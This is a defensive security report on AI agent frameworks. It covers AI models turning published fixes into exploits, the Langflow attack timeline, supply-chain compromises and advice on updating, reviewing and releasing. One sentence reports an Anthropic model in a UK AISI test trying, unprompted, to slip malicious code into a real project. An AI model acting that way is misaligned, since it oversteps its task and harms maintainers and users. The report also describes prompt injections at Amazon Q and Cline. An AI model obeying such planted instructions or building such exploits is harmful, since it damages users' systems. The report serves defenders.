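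The results on Windows show that closed code offers limited protection. Xiao and colleagues gave the models 21 fixes to the Windows kernel without its source code, and Mythos Preview built eight attacks that gave an ordinary account full control, at a cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, yet the model could trigger 13 of those 14. A low rating is therefore a weak reason to postpone an update, although triggering a flaw is only the first step of an attack.

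The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine by itself. An attack on real users would also have to escape the browser's sandbox, reach its targets and avoid detection. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), written for the research organization Epoch AI, reports that GLM 5.3 built an attack on the full browser for about $1,000 in computing costs. The attack could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as a web page loaded. GLM 5.3 has downloadable weights, so anyone can run it without the developer's safeguards.

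The attack worked on all six Firefox releases from September 17 to October 26, 2026, and took the model between 12 and 48 hours each time, according to the Russian news report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). In every case, the model used the same unpublished flaw to get out of the browser's isolated process. The six successes are therefore less independent than they look, and the public fixes alone might not have been enough for the attack to work. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw on October 27. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

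Restricting the strongest models seems to delay attackers by only a few months. Lbath and colleagues note that GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 built complete attacks in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%.

Browser attacks of this kind require unusual skill because the attacker has to turn a memory error into control of the program. Many flaws in agent frameworks are easier to exploit. If the code is missing a login check, for example, the attacker only has to send a request. For these flaws, a model may help attackers mainly by reading every new change in thousands of projects and picking out the security fixes.

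### What the public records show so far

If attackers were already doing this on a large scale, the time from disclosure to attack should be shrinking. The US cybersecurity agency CISA catalogs flaws when it has reliable evidence that someone has exploited them. Lbath and colleagues measured the time between a flaw's CVE record and its entry in this catalog. The median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Each year, 24 to 30% of the entries appeared on or before the day of the CVE record.

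These figures include only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their records. This limit makes the years comparable, since attackers have had four years to use a flaw from 2022 but only months to use a recent one. The first attack comes before CISA lists a flaw, so a median of 2 to 5 days doesn't mean that users have that long to install a fix.

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat trend. Defenders may have handled twice as many published flaws, a larger share of them severe, without falling behind. Alternatively, attackers may not yet use these models at scale, or may use them in ways that the catalog doesn't record. The records can't show which explanation is correct.

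The second reading is at least as plausible for agent frameworks. The 2026 figures cover only CVE records published up to mid-July, before GLM 5.3 came out in August, so they don't show what attackers did once a comparable model was free to download. The median also measures only speed, so it would stay the same if attackers built ten times as many attacks at the same pace. And a median of two days can't fall much further, because CISA needs time to confirm an attack.

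Other measures give conflicting results. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, tracks the average time from a fix to the first known attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, and Mandiant estimates about −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began before the fix on average. Most of the fall came before language models were finding flaws in real software. The median time from a CVE record to public attack code, however, was 1 or 2 days from 2020 to 2025 and rose to 5 days in 2026. This is weak evidence that attackers have slowed down, because they don't need to publish their code.

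A fast update helps only against attacks that start after the fix. If attackers are already using a flaw when the notice appears, the owner has to rely on whatever limits were in place beforehand.

### Twenty hours at Langflow

Langflow, a framework for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen, shows how quickly an attack can follow an advisory. Its first serious flaw, CVE-2025-3248, let attackers run their own code on a Langflow server, and CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in May 2025. The second, CVE-2026-33017, became public on March 17, 2026, and Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records what followed almost minute by minute.

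Langflow users build programs called flows, and a flow's owner can make it public so that others can use it without logging in. The server's public address for building these flows also accepted a replacement flow from the caller. Flows can contain Python code, which the server ran without a sandbox, so a stranger could take over the server with a single request. BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

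Sysdig, which sells attack-detection tools, set up decoy Langflow servers with several cloud providers within hours of the advisory.

| Time (UTC) | Time since the advisory | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 17, 20:05 | 0 | Langflow's advisory appeared on GitHub |
| March 18, 16:04 | 20 hours | The first attack reached a decoy |
| March 18, 16:05 to 16:39 | 20 to 21 hours | Three more addresses sent the same test |
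| From about 17:00 | 21 to 24 hours | Attackers with their own scripts looked through files and tried to install more software |
| March 18, 20:55 | 25 hours | An attacker copied the server's stored settings, where Langflow owners usually keep passwords and keys |

Sysdig counted six IP addresses in 48 hours. The first four probably belonged to one person using a scanning tool, and their requests only checked whether the attack worked. The later attackers searched for configuration files and databases, and two of them sent what they found to the same server. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) puts the first successful theft just before the 25-hour mark.

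No attack code was public at the time. Sysdig concludes that the attackers worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable address and explained how attackers could inject code. The flaw was simple enough to exploit from that description, without comparing versions of the program. Nothing in Sysdig's account shows that the attackers used AI.

Owners may have had less than 20 hours to act, because Sysdig set up its decoys after the advisory and would have missed any attack before then. But attacks on decoys don't show how many real installations were broken into. CISA had not added the flaw to its catalog when Sysdig published its findings on March 19, two days after the advisory, so an owner who waited for the listing would have acted after the attacks began.

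BeyondMachines names 1.9.0.dev8, a development version, as the first with the fix. Organizations that install only finished releases may have had to block the vulnerable address or switch off public flows instead.

Sysdig presents the case as part of a dramatic acceleration in attacks. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 CVE records and puts the median time from disclosure to attack at 771 days in 2018 and a few hours in 2024. The flat trend in CISA's catalog doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the catalog figures start in 2022 and leave out slow attacks. But a median of 771 days must include many attacks that began years after disclosure, and recent flaws haven't had time for such late attacks, which lowers their median. Attacks have probably sped up since 2018, but by less than the Zero Day Clock figures suggest.

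### Counting exposed instances

The attackers could use the Langflow flaw only on servers they could reach, and the number of those servers is hard to estimate. Sysdig infers that it is large from Langflow's 145,000 GitHub stars, but stars are a poor measure of how many people have made a program reachable from the internet.

Scanning companies measure exposure more directly by sending requests to a huge number of internet addresses and looking for a reply typical of the program, such as the title of its login page. Published counts of exposed OpenClaw instances range from tens of thousands to more than 500,000, but counts can differ this much even if no scanner made a mistake.

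Suppose strangers can reach 50,000 instances on any given day, so a one-day scan would find 50,000. Home internet connections change address, and people delete cloud servers and start new ones. If 10% of the instances move to a new address each week, a company that counts every address it sees over 12 weeks gets 50,000 + 12 × 5,000 = 110,000. If each instance also answers at two addresses, the total is 220,000.

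Few of these may be open to a particular attack. If 60% of the 50,000 require a login that the attack can't get past, 20,000 remain. If half of those have the fix, the attack works on 10,000. The headline number for the same situation could therefore be 10,000 or 220,000, depending on what the company counts.

| Source of difference | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| Date | A count from OpenClaw's fastest growth soon becomes outdated |
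| Period | A running total includes instances that have since gone offline |
| Duplicates | One instance with several addresses counts more than once |
| Recognition | A loose test also picks up related programs and decoys |
| Meaning of "exposed" | Reachable instances outnumber those with a known flaw |

Scanners usually can't test whether an attack works, because that would mean breaking in. Instead, they compare the instance's version number, if it reveals one, with the advisory. This method can flag patched software when a project also fixes older versions. For example, a scanner that treats every OpenClaw version below 2026.8.1 as flawed would wrongly include the long-term version 2026.7.33, which contains the same audit fixes.

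A count is therefore useful only when published with its date, its method and whether it covers reachable or vulnerable instances. Repeated counts by the same company are better evidence of a trend than counts by two different companies. For an individual owner, the total matters less than whether their own instance is reachable, which they can check by trying to connect to it from outside their network.

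### How fast users update

The best long-term evidence on installing fixes comes from desktop programs. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study of 8.4 million computers with flawed versions of ten programs, including Chrome, Firefox and Adobe Reader. Half of the computers had the fix after 27 days with silent updates, which install without asking the user, and after 41 days with manual updates.

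To estimate how many were still vulnerable on other days, assume that the same fraction of the remaining computers gets the fix each day. If half have it after *h* days, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

On day 5, this gives 2^(−5/27), or about 88%, with silent updates and 2^(−5/41), or about 92%, with manual ones.

| Days since the fix | Still vulnerable, silent updates | Still vulnerable, manual updates |
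|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 98% |
| 5 | 88% | 92% |
| 30 | 46% | 60% |
| 90 | 10% | 22% |

Silent updates halve the number of vulnerable computers by day 90, but they make almost no difference on the first day. An attacker who needs 20 hours to use a flaw, as happened with Langflow, finds nearly everyone unprotected with or without silent updates. To have 90% of users safe by day 5, a project would need half of them to update within a day and a half.

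The formula is a simplification, because updating in the study tended to start quickly and then slow down. Chrome's patches reached half of the vulnerable computers in 15 days. At that rate, the formula predicts that they would reach 90% in 50 days, but they took 246. Part of the reason is that the study included programs that people had installed but rarely opened. Real figures may therefore be somewhat better than the table in the first days and much worse later. Even so, a median of 86% of computers were still vulnerable when the first known attack on a flaw appeared, close to the estimate for day 5.

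The data are also more than ten years old and describe desktop programs. No comparable measurement exists for the agent frameworks OpenClaw or Langflow. Verizon reports that in 2025 organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack. Sysdig puts the median time for an organization to install a fix at about 20 days.

Shared code creates another delay. In the older study, 80 flaws affected code shared by two programs, and the second program got its fix a median of 11 days after the first. During those days, attackers could learn from the first fix how to attack the second program. Companies that build products on Langflow or LangChain face a similar delay, because they have to adopt the framework's fix and release their own update before their customers are safe.

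### Securing an installation and keeping it up to date

No owner can count on acting faster than every attacker, so an installation should be hard to reach and hold little worth stealing, even while it has an unknown flaw. The steps below are in the recommended order.

| Step | What to do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List every copy of the framework, including test copies, containers and products built on it | Compare the list with the programs that are actually running |
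| Private address | Accept connections only from the same machine or a private network | Try to connect from a phone on mobile data |
| Authentication | Require a login and switch off any automatic one | Open the page in a private browser window |
| Limited credentials | Create separate keys and accounts with only the access the agent needs | Try something the key should not allow |
| Isolation | Run the agent in a sandbox, a virtual machine or a spare computer | Ask it to read a harmless test file outside its limits |
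| Automatic updates | Check for new versions at least daily and install security fixes without waiting for a person | Look up when the last update ran |
| Confirmation | Restart the program and read the version it reports | Compare it with the fixed version in the advisory |

An inventory of installations comes first because owners can't update copies they have forgotten. Data science teams often set up Langflow servers that don't follow the company's usual update schedule, according to Sysdig. A developer's abandoned trial installation may still hold a working key to the company's cloud account.

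A private address is probably the most effective defence against attacks like the one on Langflow. Suppose a framework checks for updates once a day at a random time, the fix comes out with the advisory, and attackers arrive 20 hours later. By then, 20/24 of installations would have updated, leaving one in six unpatched. On a private network, attackers still couldn't reach those installations directly. Owners who run OpenClaw from its container images should first check whether the Gateway is private, because in those images it isn't by default.

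A private address isn't enough by itself. CVE-2026-25253 allowed a hostile web page to reach a local OpenClaw through the owner's browser, and prompt injections arrive in emails or documents the agent was supposed to read. Logins can also fail if the flaw is in a part of the program that doesn't require one, as with Langflow's public flows. Sysdig advises putting a separate login in front of the whole program, so that strangers can't reach any part of it without logging in first. BeyondMachines also advises owners to switch off Langflow's automatic login, which is on by default.

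Limiting an agent's credentials and isolating it reduce what an attacker can get after breaking in. For example, an agent that only sorts invoices can have a separate email address that receives nothing else, so that its account can't be used to reset the owner's bank password. Restricting outgoing connections also helps. The Langflow attackers had the server send its secrets to a machine they controlled, which would have failed if the server could contact only a short list of services. An agent that browses the web can't work with such a short list, so keeping valuable keys off its machine is more important.

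Sysdig recommends software that watches for suspicious behavior, such as a program opening a shell and then contacting an unfamiliar server. This can catch attacks that exploit unknown flaws. But agent frameworks routinely open shells and contact servers, so monitoring them is likely to produce more false alarms than monitoring an ordinary web server.

Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence as moderate for automatic updates and for dividing a program into isolated parts. They found no measured effect for limiting permissions or for isolating systems that can't receive updates, although experts widely recommend both. No study they found tested any of these measures against an attacker using a language model. Limiting permissions is still worth doing because it takes little effort and the reasoning behind it is simple.

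Owners often resist automatic updates because an update may break something. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, 3% of automated security updates to dependencies broke the project's build. Owners can reduce this risk by choosing a version that receives only fixes and by keeping a backup of the previous version. Automatic updates can also install a malicious release, so some owners delay routine updates for a few days but not urgent fixes.

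It is easy to forget to restart a program after updating it. Firefox downloads updates in the background but keeps running the old code until the user restarts it. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft's update service for companies typically offers a fix to 90% of devices within seven days but doesn't force a restart until day 11. OpenClaw's Gateway runs continuously, so it can keep using the old code for weeks after the new files arrive. Containers can also end up running old code if the owner updates the program but later restarts it from an old image. The owner should therefore check the version of the running program rather than rely on the installer's message.

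If no fix is available yet, or the owner can't install it in time, the safest response is to disconnect the program from the internet or switch off the affected feature. Anyone whose instance was exposed while it had a serious flaw should assume that its keys have leaked, even if they have since updated it. BeyondMachines advises Langflow owners to cut off access before replacing every key and password the server used. If they replace the keys and passwords first, an attacker who is still inside can copy the new ones.

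## Reviewing contributions from strangers

Installing updates quickly protects users only if the updates contain no malicious changes. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source framework, and the maintainers often know nothing about the author beyond an account name. Most contributors want to help, but a planted flaw can look exactly like a beginner's mistake.

### From proposal to merge

On GitHub, a contributor copies the project, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which shows the maintainers the lines added or removed. Automated jobs build the program with the change and run the project's tests. A maintainer then reads the change, asks for corrections if necessary, and merges it into the code for the next release.

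| Step | What the maintainers can see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The changed lines, the author's explanation and the account's history | Who controls the account, and whether the same person controls others |
| Automated tests | Whether the program still does what the tests check | Any behavior that no test checks |
| Human review | What the changed lines do | Their effect on distant code, and the contents of compressed files |
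| Merge | Which account accepted the change | Whether someone has stolen or is misusing that account |

To test a change, the project has to run the stranger's code on a machine it controls, often before anyone has read it. If that machine holds a password or a key, the code may be able to copy it.

In an agent framework, part of the program is plain English, such as the instructions the model reads on every run. One added sentence can make an agent delete files, and tests and code scanners are unlikely to catch it. Reviewers should read changes to this text as carefully as changes to the code that runs commands.

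### Three planted flaws in Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers of the Linux kernel would notice planted flaws. They sent patches of one to four lines from anonymous email addresses. Each patch looked like a small repair but supplied the one missing condition for a vulnerability in the surrounding code. One patch, for example, released memory that an error message could still use. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a mistake to take control of a program.

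The researchers' own record, *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021), covers three flawed patches. Reviewers rejected one after pointing out that Linux had accepted an almost identical patch in 2019 and later removed it because it created the same kind of memory flaw. In the other two, reviewers found other faults but missed the planted ones. The researchers also meant a fourth patch to be flawed, but it turned out to be correct, and the maintainers merged it.

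The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board confirmed that none of the flawed code reached the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. But a real attacker would have corrected the faults reviewers pointed out and resubmitted the patches with the planted flaws still in them. The researchers stopped before resubmitting, so nobody knows whether a second round of review would have caught the flaws.

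The experiment is also far too small to estimate how often reviewers miss planted flaws. If they miss two of three, their true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 99%. The experiment does show that competent reviewers can find something wrong with a patch of a few lines and still miss the dangerous part.

Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper on the experiment because they had studied the kernel community without its consent. By then Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, had banned the whole university from contributing. The advisory board had 435 of the university's earlier changes rechecked, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. More than 80 developers helped, and Kroah-Hartman reverted 37 patches, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. The researchers maintain that none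 of their other patches was deliberately bad. If so, dozens of people had to recheck years of honest work because three dishonest patches had made it suspect.

The board's recommendations included an internal review of patches before they reach the kernel community, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). A framework could similarly require people who send AI-written code to read and run it first.

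During the experiment, one of the researchers asked Kroah-Hartman about the risk of malicious contributors. He replied that everyone makes mistakes, so every patch needs checking, whoever sent it. He said trust in kernel development means expecting people "to be around to fix it" when they are wrong, rather than expecting them to be right every time.

### The patient contributor at xz

An attacker can earn that kind of trust. xz is a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and for years one volunteer did most of the work on it. An account under the name Jia Tan spent more than two years sending useful changes and gained the right to merge code and publish releases. Two releases then contained a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. Version 5.6.0 came out in late February 2024 and 5.6.1 on March 9, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024).

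Most of the backdoor was in two compressed files in the public code, disguised as test data. The line that unpacked and ran them was only in the release archives, the packaged copies that Linux distributions download and build. Anyone reviewing the public code would have seen two unreadable files and nothing that ran them. The one visible clue was that no test in version 5.6.0 used the files.

The target was OpenSSH, the remote-login program. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to use a library that loads xz's code. Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. He traced the slow logins and the errors to xz and published his findings on March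 29.

*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) recounts that the contributor had spent the previous weeks dealing with errors the backdoor caused. Version 5.6.1 contained several of these "fixes". The contributor thus passed Kroah-Hartman's test by staying around and repairing what broke.

People cite xz both as a success of public review and as a failure. It was a success because an outsider, Freund, found the backdoor about a month after its first release, when it had mostly reached only pre-release versions of Linux. He could compare the release archive with the public code and point to the line that didn't belong. With a closed program, he would still have noticed the slow logins but would probably have had to ask the company that made it to explain them.

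But nobody caught the backdoor before it was released. Freund, who stresses that he is not a security researcher, wasn't looking for one. He found it because it slowly searched through a lot of data in memory each time OpenSSH started. A better-written backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The failure seems to lie mainly in the review before merging, which offers little protection when the attacker is a maintainer. Scrutiny after the release caught the backdoor, but with a good deal of luck. One case can't show how often backdoors are caught this way, because those that nobody has found don't appear in the record. The case gives maintainers reason to be suspicious of files that people can't read. A project can require contributors to include a short script that generates any compressed test file, so that reviewers can check the file's contents.

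The xz attacker needed years of patient work, which has probably kept such attacks rare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describe an AISI test in July 2026 in which an Anthropic model, without being told to, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer refused the code.

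### Amazon Q and Cline

Attackers can also avoid review altogether. In July 2025, an attacker added an instruction to the public code of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. The instruction was to delete the user's files and cloud resources, which the attacker described as a cleaning task, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

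SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a person who claimed responsibility said they had sent a pull request on July 13 and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the attacker had an access token from the project's build system. The token had overly broad permissions, so the attacker could put code straight into the repository, and the next release automatically included it. On AWS's account, the attacker didn't have to persuade a reviewer to accept the instruction. The two accounts are consistent if the pull request started a build job that could read the token, though AWS doesn't describe that step.

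Version 1.84.0, which contained the instruction, came out on July 17. It stayed available for at least 48 hours, and CyberInsider (2025) dates its replacement to July 19, four days before AWS published its notice. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but the number who received version 1.84.0 was probably lower. None of the project's own checks stopped the release, but AWS found that a syntax error in the attacker's code kept it from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems.

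The way into Cline, an open-source coding agent, was an AI assistant that its developers had set up to help sort new issues, which are public problem reports on GitHub. The assistant used Anthropic's model Claude, which read every new issue and could run shell commands. Any GitHub user could open an issue, so a stranger could write a title containing instructions for the model, as Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains.

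The sorting job had no permission to change the project's code, but it shared a cache (files that automated jobs reuse to save time) with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could leave altered files in the cache for the release job to load, and the release job had access to the publishing credentials.

The dates below come from Cline's account and from the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

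| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline added the AI sorting job |
| January 1, 2026 | Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately |
| Late January | A suspicious account opened and closed several test issues |
| February 7 | Khan sent a last email and got no answer |
| February 9 | Khan published the flaw, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong npm token |
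| February 17 | Someone used the token that was still active to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program |

Cline replaced that version, 2.3.0, after about eight hours. Its code editor extensions were not affected. Apart from the version number, the only change was a command that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline found no malicious code and no access to user data, but it does not give a download count. Users were lucky here too, because whoever published the package could have made it copy users' passwords instead.

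The flaw stayed open for 39 days after Khan reported it privately, but Cline removed it half an hour after he made the flaw public. A project that leaves security reports unanswered gives people who find flaws a strong reason to publish them before they are fixed. Cline says it is now setting up a formal process with response deadlines.

### Too many proposals to read

Maintainers of popular frameworks have very little time to review each proposal carefully. In mid-February 2026, OpenClaw had 3,400 open pull requests, according to Fort. At 15 minutes each, reading them once would take one person 850 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work.

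Besides the backlog, maintainers have to review the pull requests they accept. Version 2.0 included 16,000, about half of all those accepted, so the project accepted roughly 32,000 in nine months, or about 115 a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 29 hours a day, weekends included, not counting rejected proposals. A project at this pace needs a large team of reviewers, or many changes will get only a glance.

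The Linux kernel has a comparable number of contributors. In 2020, Kroah-Hartman put it at about 4,000 a year, a quarter of them new. The share of newcomers was much higher in OpenClaw 2.0, at 61%. Each kernel maintainer reviews changes to one part of the code. The maintainers above them trust these reviews and accept the changes without fully reviewing them again. This makes the volume manageable, but one dishonest maintainer can do a lot of damage, as happened at xz.

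AI reviewers can read every proposal, and at OpenClaw's volume it would be hard to manage without them. It is less clear how well they catch flaws planted on purpose. The flaws in Zhang and colleagues' scanner test were accidental, whereas an attacker can run a publicly available AI reviewer privately and rewrite a patch until it is no longer flagged. The patch may also contain text meant to influence the reviewer, since a model that reads strangers' code is as vulnerable to prompt injection as one that reads their emails. AI review is therefore useful for finding problems, but it shouldn't replace approval by a person.

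Volume also lets an attacker try repeatedly. If reviewers miss a planted flaw with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With a second reviewer who works independently, both have to miss the flaw, so q² takes the place of *q*. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of planted flaws:

| Attempts | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 9% |
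| 5 | 83% | 38% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 85% |

A second reviewer helps a great deal against a single attempt but much less against twenty. The formula assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, which is realistic if reviewers think the flaw is an honest mistake, as they easily could. It also assumes that reviewers don't influence each other, but a reviewer may read a change less carefully after seeing that a colleague has approved it. The real benefit of a second reviewer is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

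### Rules for merging and what they cost

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No secrets in jobs that outsiders can trigger | Stolen tokens, as at Amazon Q and Cline | Some tests have to wait for a maintainer |
| No write access for AI assistants that read public text | Prompt injection, as at Cline | People do more of the sorting |
| Two reviewers for sensitive files | Flaws that one reader misses, as in Linux | Experts' time and slower merges |
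| Slow grants of maintainer rights | Attackers who win trust, as at xz | Overworked maintainers wait longer for help |
| Limits on new accounts | Repeated attempts and sheer volume | Honest newcomers may give up |

The first two rules deserve priority because they don't depend on anyone's attention. If a job never has access to a key, it can't leak that key even when a tired maintainer overlooks a bad line of code.

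Keeping secrets away from outsiders' code is harder for an agent framework than for most programs, because a full test has to call a language model, which needs a paid API key. A project can first test outsiders' changes against a stand-in that returns prepared answers, then run the full tests after a maintainer has read the code. The key for those tests should have a spending limit and be used for nothing else.

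The rule for AI assistants has to cover more than the project's code. Cline's assistant couldn't change the code, but it could run commands and leave files where the release job would find them. Cline now considers its old setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It has removed the AI sorting jobs, plans to give any future ones read-only access and no shell, and no longer uses the shared cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. These changes mean more manual sorting and probably slower builds. A project with thousands of open issues might prefer to keep the assistant and let it suggest labels or replies that a person then applies.

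OpenClaw accepts changes too quickly for two people to review every one. Requiring a second reviewer only for changes to sensitive files would take about six hours a day, if one accepted change in ten touches those files and each second review takes half an hour. In an agent framework, sensitive files include the code that handles logins, permissions and commands, as well as the model's standing instructions, the list of dependencies and the settings for automated jobs. The rule should also apply to maintainers' own changes and to automated accounts. Otherwise it would not protect against a malicious maintainer, as at xz, or a stolen token, as at Amazon Q.

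Granting maintainer rights slowly is the weakest of these rules against a determined attacker, since the one at xz waited more than two years. Delay can also add risk, because an exhausted maintainer working alone is more likely to welcome any help. Sharing the work early but in small portions is probably better. A new maintainer might first get the right to sort issues, then to merge changes to one messaging adapter, while publishing a release still requires a second person. A project with only one active maintainer can't meet that last requirement, and its users should know that.

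Limits on new accounts reduce the number of attempts in the formula above. A project might allow each newcomer two open proposals at a time, and GitHub can hold back automated jobs on a first contribution until a maintainer approves them. These limits won't stop someone who prepares many accounts in advance, and they also restrict the honest newcomers that maintainers hope to attract. A cap on open proposals seems a fair compromise because it slows mass submissions without excluding anyone.

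A project that finds a planted flaw should recheck everything else from the same account, as the kernel developers did with the Minnesota patches. This is much easier if the project records who wrote, reviewed and merged each change. Squashing several people's work into one commit under a maintainer's name keeps the history shorter, but it can hide who wrote the flawed change and make their other work harder to find.

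## Protecting releases and dependencies

Users can receive malicious code even if maintainers review every contribution, because most users install a package rather than code directly from the repository. To publish a release, a person or an automated job packs the code into a file and uploads it to a package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The registry checks that the uploader may publish under that name, but not that the file matches the public code. Someone with stolen credentials can therefore skip the review, as happened at Cline. A dishonest maintainer can also add code at this step, as happened at xz.

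### Two malicious releases in 33 minutes

Python users usually install Microsoft Agent Framework through a PyPI package called agent-framework, which contains almost no code of its own and installs the packages that make up the framework. On November 17, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it. The times below come from SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) and Cornelißen's *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (2026), which relays timings from the security company StepSecurity.

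| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:35 | The attacker published version 1.26.1 |
| 20:57 | SafeDep's scanner flagged it |
| 21:06 | PyPI blocked it |
| 21:08 | The attacker published version 1.26.2, with the same malicious code under new file names |
| 21:12 | SafeDep's scanner flagged it |
| 21:16 | PyPI blocked it |

Another security company, Endor Labs, was faster. Its *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company's tools detected each version within three minutes. PyPI's first block removed the file but did not stop the attacker from publishing the second version two minutes later.

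Both versions used a little-known feature of Python. When Python starts, it reads certain settings files in the folder where packages are installed and runs any line in them that begins with "import". The attacker added such a file, so the malicious code ran whenever any Python program started in that environment, even if nobody used the framework. The code copied passwords and keys from files, settings and other running programs, and requested new access tokens from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The framework kept working normally, so users had no reason to be suspicious.

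McCarthy, Piper and Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis for the security company Wiz, found no record of version 1.26.1 in the public repository and no malicious code on its main branch. They also noticed that this version lacked the second file, containing the source code, that came with genuine releases. Outsiders could make these comparisons because the project was open, but reviewers who read only the repository would have found nothing wrong.

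In its November 25 statement, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), Microsoft confirmed that the uploads were unauthorized, but it has not explained how the attacker got in. SafeDep found that an account created on the day of the attack had the right to publish agent-framework and five related packages, and still had it a day later. PyPI doesn't show who uploaded a file, so this is a strong lead but not proof. Microsoft has closed the repository until it is sure that reopening is safe, and Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) still gave no reopening date on December 1. The closure may be a sensible precaution, but it also stops outsiders from comparing packages with the code.

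### Why neither number counts victims

McCarthy and colleagues put the package's downloads at about 41,000 a week, and both malicious versions were gone by about 21:30, 55 minutes after the first upload. A week has 10,080 minutes, so at an even rate

41,000 × 55 / 10,080 ≈ 224

downloads would fall in that time. By the times in the table, however, a malicious version was available for only 31 + 8 = 39 minutes, which gives about 159. Downloads also vary with the time of day, and many users ask for a specific older version.

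The malicious code sent what it found to a free web service that stores incoming messages. The other available figure is the number of messages that service captured, which McCarthy and colleagues confirmed was at most 50.

Neither the download count nor the message count shows how many victims there were. The download count includes security scanners and services that copy the whole registry, which download packages without running them. It also misses machines that get the package from a company's own copy, and one download can supply a hundred of them. The message count could include 20 messages from one build server that started Python 20 times, and it may miss messages that never arrived. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) cites a finding that the attacker's inbox was returning errors for too many requests. A single message may also contain the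 keys to an entire company's cloud account.

### Finding and removing a malicious release

Users can't tell from these totals whether the attack reached them. Taylor advises checking lists of installed versions, build logs, container images and internal copies of PyPI, because removing a package from the registry doesn't remove copies already downloaded. The search has to cover the file names from both versions.

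The safest way to search for a malicious version is without starting Python, which would run the malicious code again. Even Python's usual uninstall command can run it, according to KBY Technologies. Anyone who finds a malicious version should discard the environment and rebuild it from a clean image, then replace every key and password the malicious code could reach. The danger may continue after the keys are replaced, because stolen Azure tokens can stay valid for up to 24 hours, according to Cornelißen. The owner also needs to check the cloud account's logs for unfamiliar activity since the date of the attack.

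### LiteLLM, a dependency many agents share

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Agent frameworks and tool servers often depend on it, and it handles the keys to their model accounts. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month.

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build pipeline, the automated jobs that test, package and publish its code. The token for publishing on PyPI was kept in the same place. Attackers had taken over Trivy five days earlier. LiteLLM always ran the newest version of Trivy, so the altered scanner could copy the token, according to Integrity360's *When security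 scanners become the weapon*. The attackers then used the token to upload their versions directly to PyPI.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but PyPI's *Incident Report* on LiteLLM (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI runs the registry and, according to its records, the first user report came 79 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's figure would mean that PyPI blocked the package before anyone had reported it.

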